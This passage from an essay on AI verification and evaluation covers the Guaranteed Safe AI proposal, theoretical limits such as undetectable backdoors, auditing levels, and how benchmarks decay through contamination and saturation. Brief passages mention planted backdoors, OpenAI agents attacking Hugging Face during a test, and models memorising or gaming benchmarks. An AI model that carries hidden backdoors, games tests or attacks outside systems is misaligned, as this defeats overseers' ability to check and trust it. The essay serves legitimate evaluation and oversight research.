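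Even a perfect guarantee that small changes to a prompt won't change a model's behavior would be little evidence that the model is harmless. Rando and colleagues explain that a limit on changes makes sense for pictures because replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack and should change the classifier's answer. A harmful answer, however, is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Someone can ask openly for dangerous instructions without altering a prompt, and a model that always complied with such requests would still meet the guarantee because small changes would not affect its behavior.

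### Machine-checked answers

Anyone can check a mathematical proof written in Lean almost as decisively as a hash collision, without trusting the model that wrote it. They do have to trust the checking program, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a program can be a few hundred lines long. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Its solutions included proofs that anyone can download and check in minutes.

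A benchmark that uses Lean as its grader needs no answer key that could contain mistakes, and clever wording cannot make Lean accept a false step. Taylor mentions that the company Harmonic and the American Institute of Mathematics are developing a public benchmark with formally verifiable answers.

The weak point, as with Anthropic's lattice papers, is the translation into Lean. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation of a statement about differences may mean something else. A translation may also contain conditions that contradict each other. Lean will accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is greater than a million, since there are no such numbers. Depending on the mistake, a benchmark problem becomes trivial or impossible, and Lean reports no error in either case. Someone who understands both versions has to compare them, which is usually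 far less work than checking the proof because the statement tends to be much shorter.

Lean can verify individual proofs, but not the claim about ability that a benchmark score is used to support. If a model proves 90 of 100 theorems, Lean establishes that those 90 proofs are valid. The model may still have seen some of the proofs in training, and the result doesn't show how well it would do on new problems, let alone in medicine or law.

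Sun and colleagues also used Lean to check their theorems about certified robustness. This makes a mathematical error very unlikely if the formal statements match the paper, but it does not extend the certificates to more kinds of attack.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees from mathematics to what AI systems do in the world. The 17 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

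- *A world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- *A safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- *A verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how sequences relate to disease, and the verifier has to show that the risk from each order stays below a conservative limit.

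They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, giving standardised tests a 2 and saying that a strong guarantee needs at least an 8. They also compare the current state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% once they understood the theory.

Some critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Establishing an ε of one in a million by testing alone would take about three million steps without an error, under the same conditions as in real use. The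 proposal therefore moves part of the testing problem from the AI system to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, in which case accurate models must be possible. Such a model could therefore exist, perhaps inside the AI system, but people might not be able to inspect it. They acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to interpret, and suggest listing a range of things that people might do and proving safety for all of them.

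That suggestion drew sharp criticism in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online reply by a co-author of the proposal. One commenter asked how anyone could define a range that reliably covers human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A range wide enough to include everything people might do may also include disasters, in which case the verifier could prove nothing useful. Another commenter agreed that most of the plan is in its infancy or does not exist yet, but defended the part about making software more secure. Software is a reasonable place to start because a program's intended behaviour is much easier to write down than human behaviour.

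The safety specification is at least as hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can replace it with something measurable, but a system that optimises strongly for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm. They suggest narrower definitions for particular uses, or conditions stricter than safety requires. A guarantee can be no better than its specification. As they point out, most other approaches to AI safety need a specification too, but those approaches do not usually offer a guarantee.

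The common criticism that supporters expect to prove failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world is unfair. Andrew Dickson, whose essay is among the best-known critiques, wrote that most supporters believe they can do this. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper allows probabilistic specifications and asks for a quantifiable failure rate.

The full proposal was still far from practical use in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on systems that learned world models with measurable error, but presents world models that are both learned and verifiable as a vision for the next generation of agents. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, two of the proposal's authors, write that current AI technology lacks trustworthy ways to verify what systems do without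 compromising privacy.

Governments and companies may want to check each other without revealing their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes ideal verification as showing that someone follows agreed rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. A mathematical guarantee might make this possible, but the two sides would first have to agree on the rules.

### Theoretical limits

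Several mathematical results limit what any verifier can do:

- *No universal verifier.* Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever behave in a given harmful way.
- *Hard exact checks.* Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.
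- *Undetectable backdoors.* In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find.
- *Secrets in training data.* Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, prove that current approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with usefulness.

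Rice's theorem and the result on neural networks concern the hardest cases, some of which developers can avoid by building systems that are easy to verify. The backdoor result is more troubling for outside testers because it rests on the same kind of assumption as the security of digital signatures. In one version, finding an input that triggers the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature. A buyer who does not trust the developer therefore needs evidence of how the model was trained, as well as tests of its answers.

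### A validation scheme modelled on FIPS 140

Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, proposes a more practical way to borrow from cryptography. He wants CAISI to publish a set of tests for the most advanced models, starting with biodefence, child safety and the origin of AI-generated material. Government agencies could then require sellers to show which limits on a system's behaviour had been checked, how, and with what uncertainty. Taylor may have a commercial interest in the idea, because he now runs Axiomatic AI, a company that develops AI with trustworthy results.

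Taylor's model is FIPS 140, whose validation programme NIST has run since 1995. He credits the programme with creating a market for trustworthy cryptographic products. The comparison is convincing for purchasing, because a company that wants to sell to the government has a strong reason to get its product tested. Requiring safety claims to state their method and uncertainty would also improve on many current ones.

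The comparison with cryptography is weaker for the tests themselves. A laboratory can compare an encryption product's output with the one correct result for each input, but most conversations about child safety have no single correct response. Taylor answers the worry that public tests would help people evade them by pointing out that cryptographic algorithms are public too. But those algorithms rely on secret keys, whereas developers can train a model on public test questions. Publishing the method and results while keeping the questions private would avoid much of this problem.

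FIPS 140 also has weaknesses that an AI version would probably share. The faulty key generator behind the ROCA vulnerability was in certified devices, because the tests did not cover that kind of fault. Certified products may also go a long time without updates. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* examined 415 validated modules and found no recorded public update for 324 (78%), though some may not have needed one. Taylor himself describes frontier AI as a process that delivers a new system every six months, so a slow scheme would often certify models their developers had already replaced.

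A deeper objection is that a security scheme may be the wrong model for safety. Security specialists try to protect a system from outside attackers, while safety specialists study the damage the system itself might do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that security methods are therefore poorly suited to measuring harm from AI, and recommends making the analysis of attacks part of a broader safety assessment. Researchers do not even agree on what counts as a security failure, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* mentions benchmarks that include copyright violations.

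Villa and colleagues try to answer this objection by writing a security game for AI. The game specifies whether the attacker can see the model, insert training data or change prompts, and a rule called a predicate determines whether each result is helpful and harmless. The game is as exact as those in cryptography once somebody supplies the predicate. Villa and colleagues assume that this has been done, but they accept that nobody can define correctness or usefulness as an algorithm for a general-purpose system.

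Some narrow claims are easy to write as a predicate. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that an office agent never sends email outside the company. Ordinary software can check every address before a message leaves, and outsiders can test or even prove that the software works. The claim is then nearly as checkable as a cryptographic one, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But it leaves out much of what could go wrong, since the agent could still send a colleague false figures or delete a file it has permission to delete.

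## What makes a benchmark or a standard last longer?

Most useful claims about AI are broader than a rule about email addresses, so developers, buyers and regulators will keep depending on tests and commitments that become less reliable over time. Five remedies could slow this decline or make it easier to notice.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Contamination, training on the test | Saturation, faulty items | Outsiders cannot inspect the questions |
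| Renewed questions | Memorised answers | Saturation, familiar patterns | A constant supply of items, and scores that are hard to compare |
| Audit trails | Faulty items, undisclosed leaks | Saturation | Many hours of expert work |
| Outside audits | Safety claims that only the company can check | Claims that no existing test can settle | Access to company secrets |
| Planned retirement | Saturated tests that stay in use, suspicious revisions | Faults in the current version | Breaks in the record |

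### Hidden questions

The company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In early September, it doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% of the final score, to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When it launched version 5 on 27 October, such tests made up 60% of the score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 60% consists of tests of office projects, factual recall and programming at 15% each, a physics test at 10% and a test of work across business software at 5%.

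The gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to 12 in version 5. The best open-weights model in version 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, although its developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, argues that the new version removed score inflation caused by optimising for public questions.

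The published results allow a partial check of that explanation. In the table below, the last column shows the difference between Kimi and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on each test, multiplied by that test's weight in the index.

| Test | Questions | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.10 points |
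| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.08 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.60 points |

These four tests account for about 11.5 of the 12 points, so the other five roughly cancel out. More than half of the gap comes from the two tests with public questions, so secrecy alone cannot explain it. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have been public since early 2025. If Kimi's earlier scores had depended mainly on memorised questions, it should have held up fairly well there. Kimi also scored about the same on the private programming test as Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%).

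Version 5 is also harder, and harder tests widen the gaps between models' scores. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of 70 questions that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Kimi scored 45%. If both models could solve all 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, so dropping those questions would have widened the gap from 15 points to 27 with no change in either model. Scores on the new tests also depend more on how long a model computes. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score now varies by 29 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, compared with 20 in version 4.3.

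Contamination may still have helped Kimi on some tests. Kimi leads all models with 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public benchmark in the index. Researchers found that its output on that benchmark included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests.

Blind votes by users offer a rough cross-check, because a model cannot memorise prompts that people have not yet written. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 29th on the voting site Arena in late November, slightly behind its predecessor. But the same ranking puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, level with the much newer Claude Fable 5.2, so the votes and the index evidently measure different things.

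Outsiders looked for mistakes in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but they cannot do this when a benchmark is secret. FrontierCode is meant to show whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code, but Artificial Analysis lists tests and a language model as the graders. Readers cannot find out how often that model disagrees with real maintainers.

Private questions contain errors too. The company revised ambiguous or wrong items in its own factual test, AA-Omniscience, for version 5. It also published a new sample of questions, calibrated so that models score similarly on the sample and the private set. Outsiders can use the sample to judge the style of the private questions, but similar scores do not guarantee that both sets have a similar share of errors. A stronger check would be to let outside experts pick private questions at random, examine them and publish the error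 rate. The owner could then replace the questions the experts had seen.

Good private questions are expensive, so the sets tend to be small. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, and the CritPt selection has 40. With 40 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models can reach about 10 points, so GPT-6 Astra's three-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol on CritPt is very weak evidence that Astra is better. The questions also may not stay secret, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send them to a server that the developer or its partner controls.

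Hiding the questions also doesn't keep scores down as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of the benchmarks they studied were private. The top score on version 5 was 58 at launch, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later listed a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

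### Renewed questions

Some benchmarks publish their questions but keep adding new ones. LiveCodeBench takes new problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* explains, and records when each one appeared. If a model's training data end in June, an evaluator can limit the test to problems from July onwards. LiveBench applies the same idea to several subjects. The contests supply LiveCodeBench with problems at little cost, but most fields have no such source.

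The answers to forecasting questions can't leak in advance, because they don't exist when the model responds. The model states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. However, the evaluator may have to wait months for the outcomes, and the scores support claims about forecasting rather than about programming or medicine.

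Renewing a benchmark's questions makes scores hard to compare over time. If one model scored 70% on the spring questions and another scores 65% on the autumn ones, the second model may be worse or its questions may have been harder. The most reliable solution is to test both models on the same set, but developers sometimes withdraw old models. In that case, evaluators can use other models tested on both sets to estimate the difference in difficulty. If those models score 8 points lower on the autumn set on average, 65% in autumn is equivalent to roughly 73% in spring.

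This correction can hide contamination. The models might have lost those 8 points because they had memorised some of the spring questions, not because the autumn questions were harder. Adjusting for the drop would then restore the inflation that the new questions were meant to remove.

When Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. In October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 because the tests had changed. The company now publishes a separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate. IT之家 reports that the Progress Index covers major models since November 2022 and draws on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which also puts tests and models on one scale.

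Another way to delay saturation is to compare models with each other instead of scoring them out of 100. Artificial Analysis does this in part for AA-Briefcase, its test of office projects. Language models compare pairs of submissions, and the results determine each model's Elo rating. To include the rating in the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The leader's 1,812 therefore counts as 66%, and a model would need 2,500 to reach the maximum. Because the scale is tied to one reference model, a rating keeps roughly the same meaning when new models are added. But it also depends on which submissions the judging models favor and on the statistical model used to calculate the ratings. When Artificial Analysis changed only how it fits the ratings, the ratings shifted, although the order of the models stayed largely the same.

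Recent results suggest that regularly adding new problems to a benchmark does little to prevent saturation. LiveCodeBench and LiveBench are both updated this way, but Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026, as VentureBeat reported, and LiveBench's leading models were almost tied in Akhtar and colleagues' study. New problems keep answers out of the training data, but models that have mastered the old problems will also solve new ones of the same type. Benchmark makers have to make the problems harder as well, and then the old and new scores are no longer comparable.

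### Audit trails

Most of what is known about errors in coding benchmarks came out months or years after people had started to rely on the scores. In an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Ganhotra proposes a norm to change this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Four things should accompany every score:

- *Audit results*: how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed.
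- *Hidden requirements*: details that the tests demand but the task description leaves out, such as the name of a function.
- *Leakage checks*: what the makers did to detect or limit contamination.
- *A second score*: the result on a cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score is probably the most useful to a buyer. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved about 75% of all tasks on average, but 88% when tasks whose tests Aggarwal and Hu found too strict were excluded. With both scores, a buyer can see that much of the apparent room for improvement comes from flaws in the benchmark.

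A cleaner set of problems can also lower a score. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared models' results on two older coding tests. Models did much better on problems that closely resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Familiar problems may be easier, so the gaps don't directly measure contamination, but a single average score would not show them.

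Developers already disclose some of this information. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and noted that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Neither footnote, as Ganhotra quotes it, includes an estimate of how many points to subtract for memorisation.

Audits take a lot of work. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro needed about 33 minutes per task. That is a modest expense for a benchmark that influences large purchases, but a small university group may not be able to afford it. Automation can help with part of the job. BenchJack's cycle of attacks and repairs removed most opportunities for cheating on four benchmarks. Developers can train on the hidden requirements once they are published, so benchmark makers should release them together with a corrected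 version of the test.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for the private benchmarks that companies use in their announcements. A benchmark's owner could publish the number of faulty tasks and the results of the leakage checks without revealing any questions. Readers would still have to trust the owner, unless someone independent had done the checks.

### Outside audits and levels of assurance

Safety claims raise this problem in a sharper form, because the evidence often consists of company secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors get secure access to this evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit justifies:

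- *AAL-1* corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- *AAL-2* requires more access to non-public information and less trust in the company's statements. Auditors also examine the company as a whole.
- *AAL-3* and *AAL-4* go deeper still and take fewer assumptions for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

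Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the upper two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

Depending on the level, auditors would need to interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of management decisions. Tests of the finished product cannot replace this access. For example, an auditor needs internal records to find out whether a company held back an unfavourable test result. A model used only inside the company can also do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could study the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

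Auditors should also be able to choose their own measures, whereas under current safety frameworks the company itself selects the evidence.

The many redactions in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic show the limits of such access. According to Globaia, METR itself said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. An audit of this kind moves the public's trust from the developer to the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and independent.

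Brundage and colleagues suggest protections including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which assess frontier models, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors.

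The case for auditing rests largely on experience in other industries, such as finance and consumer products. Nobody can carry out an AAL-3 audit yet, so nobody knows how many more problems it would find than an AAL-1 audit. Some laws, such as the one in Illinois, already require audits, and the results of those audits may provide better evidence. But even a perfect audit would not fix a saturated test. An auditor with full access to Claude Opus 4.6 would have had the same trouble as Anthropic in ruling out dangerous cyber abilities.

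### Planned retirement

An audit of an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Benchmarks and capability thresholds could include similar conditions from the start.

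A withdrawal rule would state when a test stops counting. It should require more than statistical ties between the leading models. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the next three models scored 42%, but with 132 tasks the standard error of that difference can be as high as 6 points. A rule based only on ties among the top four would have retired the test on the day it was released. A better rule would also require the leaders' scores to be close to the noise ceiling that an audit had established. Separately, a test could be withdrawn when auditors find that too large a share of its items are faulty or leaked.

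A rule can also apply to individual questions. The company selected the hard CritPt questions by excluding every question that all seven models had solved each time. It applied this rule once, at launch, but could reapply it at fixed intervals.

Evaluators should have an audited successor ready before they retire the old test. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's tasks only after recommending the benchmark, and had to retract the recommendation as a result. Evaluators also need to run both tests on the same models for a period so that they can link the two scales. The EU's Code of Practice applies a related idea to safety frameworks by requiring a risk tier that the developer's models have not yet reached.

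*A review date* forces the owner to reconsider a benchmark or standard even when nobody complains. The clearest example is NIST, which sets dates years ahead for retiring vulnerable cryptographic methods. AI benchmarks change too fast for that schedule, and a review every six months might suit them better. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months could serve the same purpose for its thresholds.

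Artificial Analysis already follows parts of this approach. It labels old tests as legacy and marks SciCode as under review. In September, it announced that version 5 of its index would have a larger private share. It had held back earlier changes to keep the index stable while developers launched major models. But it removed GPQA Diamond, which it considered saturated, in what it called an immediate interim update, so users had little time to prepare.

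Rules set in advance would also protect an evaluator's reputation. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index, OpenAI's agent overtook Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis had a good reason to replace the benchmark, but a rule published beforehand would have shown that it did not time the change to favour anyone.

A test that all the leading models have mastered can still distinguish between small or older ones, and some developers have no better way to show their progress. Maintainers can keep the results available rather than delete them, and add a legacy label to warn buyers not to use them to choose between the strongest models.

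For a capability threshold, the rule has to specify what happens between the old test and the new one. Otherwise, a developer could retire a test because its model did too well on it, then release the model before a replacement exists. The safer default is to treat the threshold as crossed until a new test gives good evidence that it is not. OpenAI chose to do this for cyber abilities in February and August 2026, but a written rule would have required it.
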